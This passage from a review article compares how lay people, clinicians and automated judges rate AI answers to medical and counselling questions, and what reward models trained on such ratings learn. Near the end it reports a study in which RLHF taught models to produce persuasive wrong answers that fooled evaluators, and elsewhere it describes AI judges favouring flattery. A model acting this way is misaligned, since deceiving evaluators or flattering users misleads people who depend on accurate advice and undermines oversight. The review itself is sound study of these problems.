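| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

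The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT, scoring it 1.2 points above Gemini on completeness. Lay raters' trust scores for the same two models differed by only 0.15 points. The researchers conclude that lay people rated all three models about equally well, but this is true only of trust. Lay people ranked the models in the same order as the physicians on actionability (whether the advice gives clear steps to take), and almost as decisively, but they reversed that order on ease of understanding.

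A reward model trained on these lay ratings would therefore favour ChatGPT or Gemini depending on which question the raters had answered. If they had only picked the better answer overall, the outcome would depend on how much weight they happened to give to each quality. (Part of Claude's low completeness score may be due to the study's design, which capped its answers, but not the others', at 300 tokens, or a little over 200 words.)

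Afolabi and colleagues correlated the ratings within each model's 30 answers to see whether the two groups agreed about individual answers, which averages for whole models don't show. Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate (a correlation of −0.37) or more complete (−0.38). This fits the trade-off between detail and clarity in the theoretical models. But the researchers calculated 45 correlations, and about two would pass the usual significance test by chance. Eight passed, and these two were the only negative ones among the eight.

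Lay trust correlated with physician-rated logical consistency for ChatGPT (0.50) and Gemini (0.45), but it correlated clearly with medical accuracy only for Gemini (0.47, compared with 0.03 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Claude). Lay readers can judge whether an argument is consistent without the medical knowledge needed to check its facts.

All these correlations understate the underlying agreement, because both panels' ratings were noisy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of a panel's average rating was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay people. Random disagreement within the panels multiplies the correlation between them by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, so even if the two groups had held identical opinions, the expected correlation would have been only about 0.5. Compared with that ceiling, lay trust in Gemini's answers correlated with accuracy about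 as strongly as the study could detect, while lay trust in ChatGPT's answers hardly correlated with it at all.

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. The study compared physicians' answers with several AI versions, in which a model answered the question formally, answered it in simple language, or rewrote the physician's answer for a general audience. Half of the 100 questions came from MedQuAD, a collection based on US government health websites, and half from iCliniq, an online consultation service. Medical professionals rated accuracy, style and precision, while patients rated trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone. Both groups used scales from 1 to 5 and did not know who or what had written each answer.

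| Version | MedQuAD: expert-rated accuracy | MedQuAD: patient trust | iCliniq: expert-rated accuracy | iCliniq: patient trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer | 5.0 | 2.50 | 5.0 | 4.60 |
| Claude, formal | 5.0 | 3.40 | 5.0 | 4.65 |
| Claude, simple language | 4.5 | 3.80 | 1.5 | 4.75 |
| GPT-5, formal | 4.0 | 3.60 | 4.5 | 4.70 |
| GPT-5, rewriting the physician | 4.0 | 4.50 | 3.0 | 4.95 |

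On the iCliniq questions, asking Claude for simple language cut its accuracy score from 5.0 to 1.5 but slightly raised patients' trust. The correlation between expert-rated accuracy and patient trust is about −0.58 across all 14 versions of the MedQuAD answers and about 0.17 across the 13 iCliniq versions. The iCliniq version that patients trusted most scored 3.0 for accuracy, against an average of 3.1, so choosing by trust would have done no better than choosing at random.

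The expert scores are weak evidence, though. Barone and colleagues don't give the number of experts, but several accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 2.83. On a five-point scale, that can only come from two ratings, a 1 and a 5. GPT-5's 3.0 for rewriting on iCliniq is one such score, so one expert apparently gave it a 5 and the other a 1. One precision score has the same standard deviation but a mean of 4.0, which is impossible on this scale. The paper also calls the expert assessment "simulated" early on, although the appendix describes a human panel. Claude's drop in accuracy doesn't depend on such a disagreement, since its scores fit two 5s before the change and a 1 and a 2 after it.

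### Trust in inaccurate answers

A more direct test is to sort answers by accuracy before showing them to lay people. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) did this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, using 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered physicians answer the public. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. A language model answered each question, and four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate (yes, maybe or no). By their combined verdicts, 56% of the answers had high accuracy and 44% low.

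The researchers then assembled 30 accurate AI answers, 30 inaccurate ones and 30 answers by HealthTap doctors, and recruited 300 lay participants for three experiments. In the first two, each participant saw ten answers. When asked whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer, participants were right 50% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing. Without knowing the source, they rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors'. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were just as willing to follow the advice.

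One of the study's questions is whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI said surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Someone who doesn't know the cause may think the AI's answer is simply more cautious.

Length doesn't explain the result, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, with no significant difference. The "low accuracy" label is broad, however. An answer with three verdicts of "maybe" and one "yes" was labelled this way, so the group could include answers that no physician had called wrong. The doctors' answers were also easy to beat on presentation, and some of the published examples are misspelt and disjointed. Lay people may have noticed accuracy to some extent, since they rated only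 the accurate AI answers clearly above the doctors'. The study shows that inaccuracy, as these physicians defined it, was not enough to make lay people rate an AI's answers below a real doctor's.

*Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) helps explain what earns such trust. In the study, 99 American readers compared pairs of articles debunking the same false claim about COVID-19, one by a professional fact-checker and one by a language model. The articles were of similar length and appeared in random order, and readers didn't know that AI was involved. In 495 comparisons, readers preferred the AI article 62% of the time on each of three criteria, which were clarity, including the necessary information and persuasiveness. The results are so similar that readers may have formed one overall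 impression and applied it to all three.

Readers said they liked the AI articles' focus, neutral tone and professional feel, including their references to reputable sources. Zhou and colleagues note that some of these citations were wrong or did not exist. No expert rated the articles, and nobody checked their factual quality. Automated measures of style found less use of evidence and less certainty in the AI texts, but they are a poor substitute for expert judgment, so the study doesn't establish that readers preferred worse articles. It shows that lay readers can prefer AI text even when it isn't longer, partly because of signs of reliability that they don't verify.

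### Emotional support

In the medical studies, lay people and experts used different scales. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) came closer to giving both groups the same task. They had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Raters then looked for nine behaviours of three types. Soothing comforts the person, reframing offers another way to see the situation, and endorsement accepts the person's account of what happened and who is to blame. Endorsement is close to sycophancy, although agreeing with someone who has been treated badly can be appropriate.

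Two expert annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 replies without knowing which instruction had produced them. Ninety-four American adults rated those replies and 30 others, using the same rubric adapted for lay people. About three adults rated each reply. Chi and colleagues compared the lay majority's ratings with the experts' ratings wherever the two experts agreed on whether a behaviour was present.

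The lay majority found 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had confirmed, a sensitivity of 60%. It correctly left 86% of confirmed absences unmarked, which is its specificity. For reframing, sensitivity was 67% and specificity was 80%. For soothing, they were 86% and 59%. Lay people thus often saw soothing where the experts saw none, and often missed endorsement. With only 30 instances, the true sensitivity for endorsement could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so endorsement may be no harder to spot than reframing.

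The next table shows agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Large differences between ratings lower it more than small ones.

| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max with expert average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
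| Claude Sonnet 5 with expert average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

On soothing and reframing, the two experts agreed with each other more than lay people agreed with them. On endorsement, lay people differed from the experts no more than the experts differed from each other. Averaging removes some noise, which makes lay agreement look higher, but the experts' disagreement still makes them an uncertain reference for endorsement, the behaviour of most concern. The result for the 30 confirmed instances is firmer, because the experts agreed on those and the lay majority still missed 12.

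The lay participants also rated how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. The friend's replies averaged 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78, a difference smaller than the researchers had decided in advance would matter. In the full set of 8,930 replies, the friend endorsed more and reframed less than the therapist, but the lay ratings did not reflect this difference. A reward model trained on them would have little basis for scoring either style higher. Chi and colleagues did not ask the experts which replies were more helpful, so the study does not show that experts would have preferred the therapist's.

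### Where users and professionals agree

The clearest contrary evidence also concerns mental health. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared a therapist's answer with one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama for each of 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists reply. Each of 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists rated both answers to three questions, and the researchers didn't mention AI until the ratings were finished. The five-point scales covered clarity, encouragement, respect, overall liking and whether the response answered the question. Therapists also judged whether each answer was professionally acceptable.

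Users and therapists both preferred the AI answers on every scale and for every model. Every difference was highly significant for the users. For the therapists, all 18 differences were significant at the 5% level, but only three, including the professional acceptability of Gemini's answers, remained significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. Weaker statistical results are expected with so few therapists. Shekar and colleagues cite an earlier study of an online forum in which expert evaluators found ChatGPT's answers to patients better and more empathetic than physicians'.

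These results show that professionals don't always dislike what the public likes, but they are less informative about training. Before the survey, Wang and colleagues checked all the answers by hand to make sure none contained harmful content, which may have removed the answers on which the two groups would have disagreed. The therapists' answers were forum posts of varying quality rather than samples of actual therapy. A reward model also has to compare AI answers with each other, and the two groups could disagree about which is best even if both prefer AI answers on average.

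The therapists also remained wary of language models. Only about a quarter would recommend one to patients even for general mental health information, and 70% were extremely unlikely to recommend one for the kind of advice given in psychotherapy. About three quarters of the users said they would rather seek help from a human therapist. Evidently, people can approve of a particular answer without trusting its source to give further advice.

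### What lay raters can judge for themselves

When lay people and experts rate an answer differently, the lay people are not always wrong. Patients know whether they can follow an explanation, which a physician can only predict. In the study by Barone and colleagues, the physicians' MedQuAD answers received full marks from the experts but only 2.1 out of 5 from patients for comprehensibility. The patients found those answers hard to follow, which the experts' ratings did not show.

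The same goes for whether an answer feels respectful or encouraging. Automated measures are not a reason to discount readers' judgments here either. In both the COVID-19 study and the therapist study, readers found the AI texts clearer than the human ones, even though the AI texts scored as harder to read on standard readability formulas. The formulas are based on features such as word and sentence length, while readers said they valued a focused structure.

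Lay people can judge only part of some other qualities. They know whether advice gives them a clear next step, but often not whether it is the right one. They can tell whether an answer dealt with what they asked, but not whether it left out a danger they had never heard of, such as the acetaminophen in a cold medicine. Afolabi and colleagues defined trustworthiness for their lay raters as whether an answer sounded reliable and believable, so a rater who gave a plausible falsehood a high score would be answering the question correctly. A developer would be wrong to treat that score as evidence that the advice is sound.

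Chi and colleagues therefore recommend using users' ratings to assess how support feels, and clinically informed criteria to assess what a reply does. Their lay raters were judging replies to strangers, so they were less qualified to judge comfort than the people who wrote the posts would have been. A single preference label can't separate how a reply feels from what it does. In the constructed example, the seven raters who preferred the warm answer may all have been right about its warmth, but their votes also counted against the answer with the warning.

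### How far experts agree with one another

The other side of the comparison is uncertain too, as the physicians' 22.5% disagreement rate on HealthBench cases suggests. Suppose that every case has a right verdict, that two physicians judge it, and that each is independently wrong with probability $e$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$2e(1-e) = 0.225, \qquad \text{which gives } e \approx 0.13.$$

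Each physician would then be wrong about one time in eight, so a flawless grader would match any one physician only 87% of the time. The raw figure also makes agreement look better than it is, because physicians who mark most criteria as met will often agree by chance. If they judged 70% of the criteria to be met, they would disagree on 42% of cases by chance alone. Disagreement on 22.5% would then give an unweighted kappa of about 0.46, roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement.

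Scores for whole answers can be noisier still. The reliability of 0.49 in the study by Afolabi and colleagues is for the average of five physicians. By the standard formula for panels of different sizes, the reliability is about 0.16 for a single physician and 0.09 for a single lay person, and a panel would need around 21 physicians to reach 0.8. Reliability was low partly because most of the 90 answers were fairly good, so the raters had only small differences to detect. Raters would probably agree much more when comparing safe answers with dangerous ones.

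Knowing an answer's source can also sway experts. Shekar and colleagues found that experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source.

Random noise of this kind weakens the measured link between lay and expert ratings, but averaging over more experts can reduce it. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue that much expert disagreement instead comes from experts applying different but reasonable standards, so there may be no single expert judgment for a model to learn. Nine specialists in language technology and IT scored business proposals on six dimensions, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores.

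Before any adaptation, the model matched one expert's scores in 34% of cases and another's in 2%. The researchers then edited the model with information about each expert. Background such as profession and experience usually improved the match, but then adding the expert's own written criteria made it worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts described their criteria after scoring, so the descriptions may be rationalizations.

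If expert judgment is partly tacit, even a rubric carefully written by physicians can't capture all of it. But this experiment tests that idea only indirectly. The editing method was designed to insert facts into a model, and a small model may have made poor use of a long description. A larger model that reads the criteria in its prompt might do better.

Experts were not fully consistent with themselves either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight scores.

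Many medical questions have more settled answers than questions in business forecasting. Reference books give the maximum daily dose of acetaminophen, for example, whereas whether a proposal is innovative is a matter of opinion. Lin and colleagues found a similar difference between their own criteria. Their edited models matched experts about 36% of the time on technical validity, which can largely be judged from the proposal's text, but only 4% of the time on innovativeness. Physicians would probably agree most about doses and dangerous interactions, and least about how strongly to urge a visit to the doctor or how much uncertainty to express. Any physician would fail an answer that omits a known danger, but an answer that some physicians find too cautious may be acceptable to others.

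### How well automated graders match experts

OpenAI tested HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on whether answers met the criteria. It used macro F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. This score is calculated separately for met and unmet criteria, then averaged. Random guessing scores at most 0.5, and perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71, and in five of HealthBench's seven themes it scored higher than the average physician did against other physicians.

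A grader can therefore be about as good as a typical physician at this task and still make many errors. If 13% of verdicts were wrong at random, the score for a conversation with 11 equally weighted criteria would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. In the benchmark's overall score, which averages 5,000 conversations, the random part of the error would shrink to about 0.14 points. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1's grading only on the consensus criteria, so it may be more or less accurate on the rest.

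In the emotional-support study, both AI judges, working from the detailed rubric, agreed with the experts more closely than the lay raters did on all three groups of behaviour. The lay raters had also been told what to look for, so part of their difficulty seems to be recognizing the behaviour. Chi and colleagues deliberately included replies with very high and very low endorsement, which makes agreement easier, and they averaged ratings from only two experts. They also warn that AI judges may share blind spots with the models whose text they grade. Such errors would recur across answers, so averaging over more conversations would not remove them.

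## How well reward models agree with experts before any training

A reward model is given only the conversation and the answer, without the rubric a grader uses, so it has to rely on what it learned from its training labels. To test how well this works, researchers collect pairs of answers already ranked by specialist criteria and have the finished reward model score both. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Random scores would give an accuracy of about 50%, and an accuracy well below that means the model tends to score the worse answer higher.

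Developers often rely on RewardBench, a general test of the same kind whose categories include chat and safety. A high score on it may not carry over to medicine. A reward model can do well by detecting features that separate good answers from bad in ordinary conversation, but these features may be absent or misleading when two fluent answers differ in one clinical fact. Familiar prompts can also raise the score. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) point out in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2, reported a marked fall in accuracy once prompts similar to those in common training data were removed.

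Accuracy also poorly predicts the effect of optimization, because it counts every error equally. Of the two theoretical proxies, one reverses the order within the top half of the answers and the other reverses the order within the bottom half. Both would score 75% on randomly drawn pairs, but only the one that reverses the bottom half is safe to optimize hard.

### Counselling replies

The most detailed test concerns replies to people seeking counselling. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) worked with experts in social work and psychiatry to define seven principles for a good reply. Four would suit almost any assistant: empathy, relevance to the client's situation, clarity and conciseness, and avoidance of harmful language. The other three come from counselling practice. A reply should help clients explore their thoughts and feelings,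 support their autonomy and confidence, and suit their stage of change. For example, someone undecided about giving up drinking needs help thinking through their motives, while someone who has stopped needs help avoiding a relapse.

The resulting dataset, PsyCoPref, starts from 26,483 client messages taken from public sources such as Counsel Chat. For each message, four language models drawn at random from a pool of 20 each wrote a reply as a therapist. GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each of the seven principles, and the reply with the higher average counted as better. The researchers kept only pairs whose averages were at least one point apart, which gave them 34,329 training pairs. For testing, they set aside 3,291 messages and paired the best reply to each with the worst. They dropped the 29% of these pairs that were less than a point apart, which left 2,324.

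This makes the test fairly easy, since it leaves out close comparisons. Averaging also gives harm only a seventh of the weight. A reply with full marks on six principles and the lowest mark for harmful language averages 4.4, so it would count as better than a harmless reply rated 3 throughout.

To check the labels, the researchers hired two professional psychotherapists, who judged 200 random pairs on each principle and then overall. One agreed with GPT-4o's label on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 pairs (87%), so GPT-4o applied the principles about as consistently as they did. If the therapists never called a tie, both agreed with the label on 164 pairs and both contradicted it on 10. Because they worked from the same principles as GPT-4o, the check doesn't show which replies they would have chosen without those principles.

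Zhang and colleagues then tested three existing reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench, along with several of their own. They also prompted ordinary chat models for rubric-free judgments, in which the model picks the better reply without seeing the principles.

| Judge | Agreement with the PsyCoPref labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 69.2% |
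| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 88.2% |
| 8B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 | 81.7% |
| 8B reward model trained on HelpSteer2 and PsyCoPref | 97.5% |
| The two therapists, on 200 pairs | 92% and 85% |

The smaller Skywork model was only eight points better than chance, despite its high rank on the general test. But Nemotron, also a general-purpose reward model, agreed with the labels about as often as the therapists did. This suggests that generic training doesn't always leave a reward model unable to recognize what professionals value. Part of the reason may be that lay people also look for four of the seven principles.

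Model size explains only some of the spread. An 8B model trained on HelpSteer2, a general preference dataset, did far better than the Skywork model of the same size. Skywork's training data includes HelpSteer2, so the weakness must come from something else in the data or from how the developers trained on it. Asking a Llama chat model of that size which reply was better also worked much better than the Skywork reward model.

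Adding the counselling data raised the 8B model's accuracy on PsyCoPref from 81.7% to 97.5%, and its RewardBench score rose slightly, from 86.6% to 87.2%. The PsyCoPref gain is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o produced the test labels in the same way as the training labels. The model agreed with GPT-4o more often than either therapist did, so it had probably learned some of GPT-4o's labelling patterns as well as the therapists' standard.

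If the 200 checked pairs are typical, the scores can be used to estimate how often each model agrees with therapists. On average, a therapist's choice differs from the label in 11.5% of pairs, and the counselling-trained model's choice differs in 2.5%, so the model must agree with therapists in 86% to 91% of pairs. Nemotron differs from the labels in 12.7% of pairs, which gives a range of 76% to 99%. Because these ranges overlap, the test can't show whether the counselling data brought the small model closer to therapists than Nemotron was. The smaller Skywork model's range is 46% to 69%, so its result is poor even if every doubtful label is wrong.

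Training on specialist data can also fail to transfer to general preferences. In another experiment, the researchers trained 8B reward models on 10,000 examples each. The model trained only on counselling pairs scored 96.3% on PsyCoPref but 74.5% on RewardBench, where a model trained only on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. A model trained on an even mixture of the two datasets scored 95.8% on PsyCoPref and 89.6% on RewardBench. The HelpSteer2 model in this experiment scored 85.5% on PsyCoPref, almost four points more than the one in the table, which suggests that small differences between such models mean little.

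Zhang and colleagues also looked at RewardBench items where adding counselling data changed the outcome. One prompt asked how to perform an appendectomy on a spouse at home. The model without counselling data often scored a compliant answer with dangerous advice above a refusal, while the model with the data scored a firm and sympathetic refusal higher.

### Clinical answers and safety

Geng and colleagues tested reward models on medical answers with ProMedical-Bench, which covers 795 medical instructions. Licensed physicians checked each response against a rubric written for that instruction, and their agreement was high (weighted kappa 0.88). The researchers then split the rubrics into single criteria and kept those on which the two answers being compared differed. This gave 3,625 comparisons on proficiency (mainly accuracy and completeness), 1,650 on excellence (such as empathy and coherence),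 and 230 on safety (errors such as dangerous advice or severe fabrication).

| Judge | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B (general) | 79.4% | 81.7% | 60.4% | 59.0% |
| medical_o1_verifier_3B (medical) | 77.2% | 73.3% | 53.0% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 49.7% | 52.2% | 65.6% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 91.2% | 92.1% | 65.7% | 64.8% |
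| GPT-5, prompted | 92.1% | 91.9% | 77.4% | 76.4% |
| ProMedical-RM-8B (the makers' own) | 90.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% | 86.6% |

PairRM, a general preference model from the open-source RLHFlow project, picked the more proficient answer in 79.4% of comparisons but the safer one in 60.4% (139 of 230). With so few safety pairs, the margin of error is about six points either way, so PairRM was probably a little better than chance. The medical verifier's safety accuracy of 53.0% is indistinguishable from chance. In a separate test of spotting individual violations, PairRM missed 40% and the verifier 49%. The benchmark is designed to put safety first, so a judge's overall accuracy can't exceed its safety accuracy.

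A model built for medicine did worse than a general one on every measure. The medical model has 3 billion parameters and PairRM has 8 billion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of medical training. But size alone doesn't help, since Meditron, a medical language model with 70 billion parameters, reached only 53.4% overall.

PairRM's accuracy was 19 points lower on safety than on proficiency. Geng and colleagues suggest that it confuses safety with fluent writing, but they didn't test this directly. GPT-5's accuracy also fell by 15 points and Gemini's by 26, so it is less certain that PairRM's generic training data explains its drop. Some of the drop may reflect how hard the safety pairs are, because a safety violation can be a single sentence in an otherwise excellent answer, and a judge that forms an overall impression will easily miss it.

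The winning model was built by the same team as the benchmark and had several advantages. It was trained on data from the same pipeline, and trained to judge answers one criterion at a time, as the test requires. GPT-4.1 labelled the training data. The paper's appendix also names GPT-4.1 as the adjudicator for pairwise comparisons, although the main text attributes the benchmark's labels to physicians. The winning model's safety accuracy is 87.4% in the main results, 77.4% in a later discussion and 90.3% in another table. It beats PairRM on any of these figures, but whether it beats GPT-5 depends on which figure is correct.

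### Medical images

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to questions about medical images. The researchers chose 1,026 questions covering 13 organ systems, after discarding those that at least three of five small models could answer. Twelve larger models wrote answers, and the researchers drew two at random for each question. Three general practitioners with four to five years' experience picked the better answer on six dimensions, including accuracy, relevance and overall quality.

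The researchers prompted 32 models that can read images to make the same choices. OpenAI's o1 did best, agreeing with the doctors 68.9% of the time, followed by the open model Qwen2-VL-72B at 65.3%. Five models built for medicine scored between 51.3% and 57.8%. With about a thousand cases, anything below roughly 53% could be chance. (GPT-4o's published total of 52.1% seems to be a mistake, since its scores for the 13 organ systems average about 56%.)

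These results are for prompted judges rather than fitted reward models, and the medical models may be bad at following instructions to compare two answers. The low scores also can't be compared with those on PsyCoPref, because two answers drawn at random may be almost equally good, whereas PsyCoPref kept only pairs that were far apart in quality.

It is also unclear how high a perfect judge could score. Ding and colleagues report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every answer in a sample of 84 uncertain cases, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two options. They also report that all three agreed on most dimensions, which is more informative, but they give no measure of agreement for the full set.

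Fine-tuning helped only a little. The researchers trained a 7B model to imitate a larger model's answers on another 10,000 questions, and its agreement with the doctors rose from 52.2% to 57.5%. A version trained with DPO reached 54.9%, a gain that could be due to chance. Neither method used doctors' preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how much expert labels would have helped.

### What annotators reward

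The benchmarks measure how often reward models depart from expert rankings but do little to explain why. Part of the reason is the preference data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven widely used datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a small network to break the difference between two answers into a few recurring features, had a language model describe each feature, and estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, so their results concern more open conversations.

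| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and omits criticism | +12 |
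| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Several of these preferences conflict with HealthBench's consensus criteria, which reward clarifying questions and appropriate hedging. A reward model that reproduced the HH-RLHF labels perfectly would tend to penalize both. The annotators may well be right about everyday conversation, where a clarifying question often just delays a useful answer. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn this reasonable preference for helpfulness as a general rule against uncertainty. If so, it would penalize a chatbot for asking whether a patient with a headache is pregnant.

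Generic preferences also vary between datasets. Annotators for HH-RLHF marked down answers that complied with violent or illegal requests, while Arena's users voted against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers commonly mix such datasets, so a reward model's preferences depend partly on the proportions. This may be one reason general reward models differed so much on the counselling test.

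To see how much a few labels matter, the researchers trained a 3B reward model on the Arena data and tested it on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%. It scored 8.9%, so it had learned to favour the unsafe answer. They then reversed up to 1,000 labels on the pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusals, and the score rose to 46.2% without measurable harm to the model's other abilities. The test covers requests that a chatbot should refuse, not errors such as a missed drug interaction. But the original reward model had learned its annotators' preferences quite faithfully, so more votes from the same users would not have made it safer.

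### What reward models exaggerate

Reward models can also disagree with the people whose preferences they are supposed to predict. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions were GPT-4o rewrites and would differ in little else. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice was used as the human preference.

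One example is a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. In one pair of answers, the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the jargon version uses the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". In another pair, the specific version explains that exercise lowers the risk of diabetes by reducing visceral fat, while the vague version says only that it helps with weight and supports health.

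The researchers tested four reward models trained on the Skywork collection, including an 8B Llama model like the one that scored 57.9% on PsyCoPref. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall. They disagreed more than half the time on jargon and vagueness, which is worse than guessing, but only about 15% of the time on list formatting, because people liked the lists too.

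These errors may help explain the counselling result. The PsyCoPref principles call for plain language and replies that address the client's particular situation, so a model that favours jargon and vague statements would get many PsyCoPref pairs wrong. Nobody has checked whether this happened to the Skywork models. If it did, their low score is due at least as much to a failure to learn lay preferences as to any difference between what lay people and therapists prefer.

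Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of the errors to small imbalances in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it just 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models developed a clear preference for jargon. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature in the rewritten pairs had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Jargon may have accompanied better content in the original data, so annotators who chose the content also appeared to choose the jargon.

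For flattery, by contrast, the reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, although not always in the same pairs. Three prompted chat models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing human annotators with a general-purpose AI judge could therefore make the labels favour flattery more often.

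The researchers reduced some of these biases by training the reward models further on new pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose by four or five points for lists and flattery, which the original models had not overvalued. RewardBench scores hardly changed despite the large improvement on vague answers, so the benchmark presumably would not have revealed the original fault either.

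### Shortcuts in the training data

A reward model can also score well by learning how its dataset was put together. Verhoeven and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in the PRISM and Community Alignment datasets. They trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping portions of each dataset, with every pair included in 20 portions and left out of five. This let them compare how well the model ranked each pair with and without training on it. If the probability of the right choice is 0.9 with training on the pair and 0.4 without, the model has memorized that pair instead of learning a rule that covers it.

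The answers in PRISM come from 21 chatbots. Apart from how strongly users had preferred one answer, the feature that best explained memorization was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward model had learned to recognize the style of popular chatbots and score their answers highly, so it did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually unpopular chatbot had given the better answer. In Community Alignment, one chatbot wrote all the answers, so the reward model could not use this shortcut. There it did much worse on unseen pairs from less educated users, nearly all of whom had joined in a separate second wave of recruitment.

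Only simple rules carried over to unseen pairs. The reward model predicted that longer and more compliant answers would win, and it had to memorize the cases where annotators chose a short answer or a refusal. This is a problem in medicine, where the exceptions include telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance at once. Measures of sycophancy again contributed little to the reward model's performance on either dataset.

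The reward model mostly memorized pairs in which the user had strongly preferred one answer, though ideally it would memorize close and controversial comparisons. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the training loss encourages this, because widening the score gap on an easy pair is a safe way to lower the loss. Their main experiments used a model with only 1 billion parameters, but a reduced version with a larger model led to the same conclusions. Their findings are correlational, and they held out each pair only five times, so the estimates for individual pairs are noisy.

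They recommend testing reward models on answers from chatbots or judgments from groups of users that were absent from the training data. PsyCoPref and ProMedical-Bench held out only the questions, and the same language models wrote the answers for training and testing. In PsyCoPref, some of those models won far more often than others. Reward models trained on these datasets may therefore owe part of their high scores to recognizing which language model wrote an answer.

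## Training experiments with generic and with expert reward signals

A reward model's accuracy on finished answers doesn't show what a policy will learn from it, because training pushes the policy toward answers unlike those in the test. To find out, researchers have to train a policy on one signal and judge it by another. Such an experiment is most informative when the final judge plays no part in the reward and the training runs differ in only one way, but few experiments meet both conditions.

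### Approval without correctness

In an early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models with ordinary RLHF on two tasks with known right answers: answering questions about long passages and solving programming problems. Human evaluators then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct.

RLHF made the models better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct) rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, but training produced more persuasive wrong answers because they earned reward.

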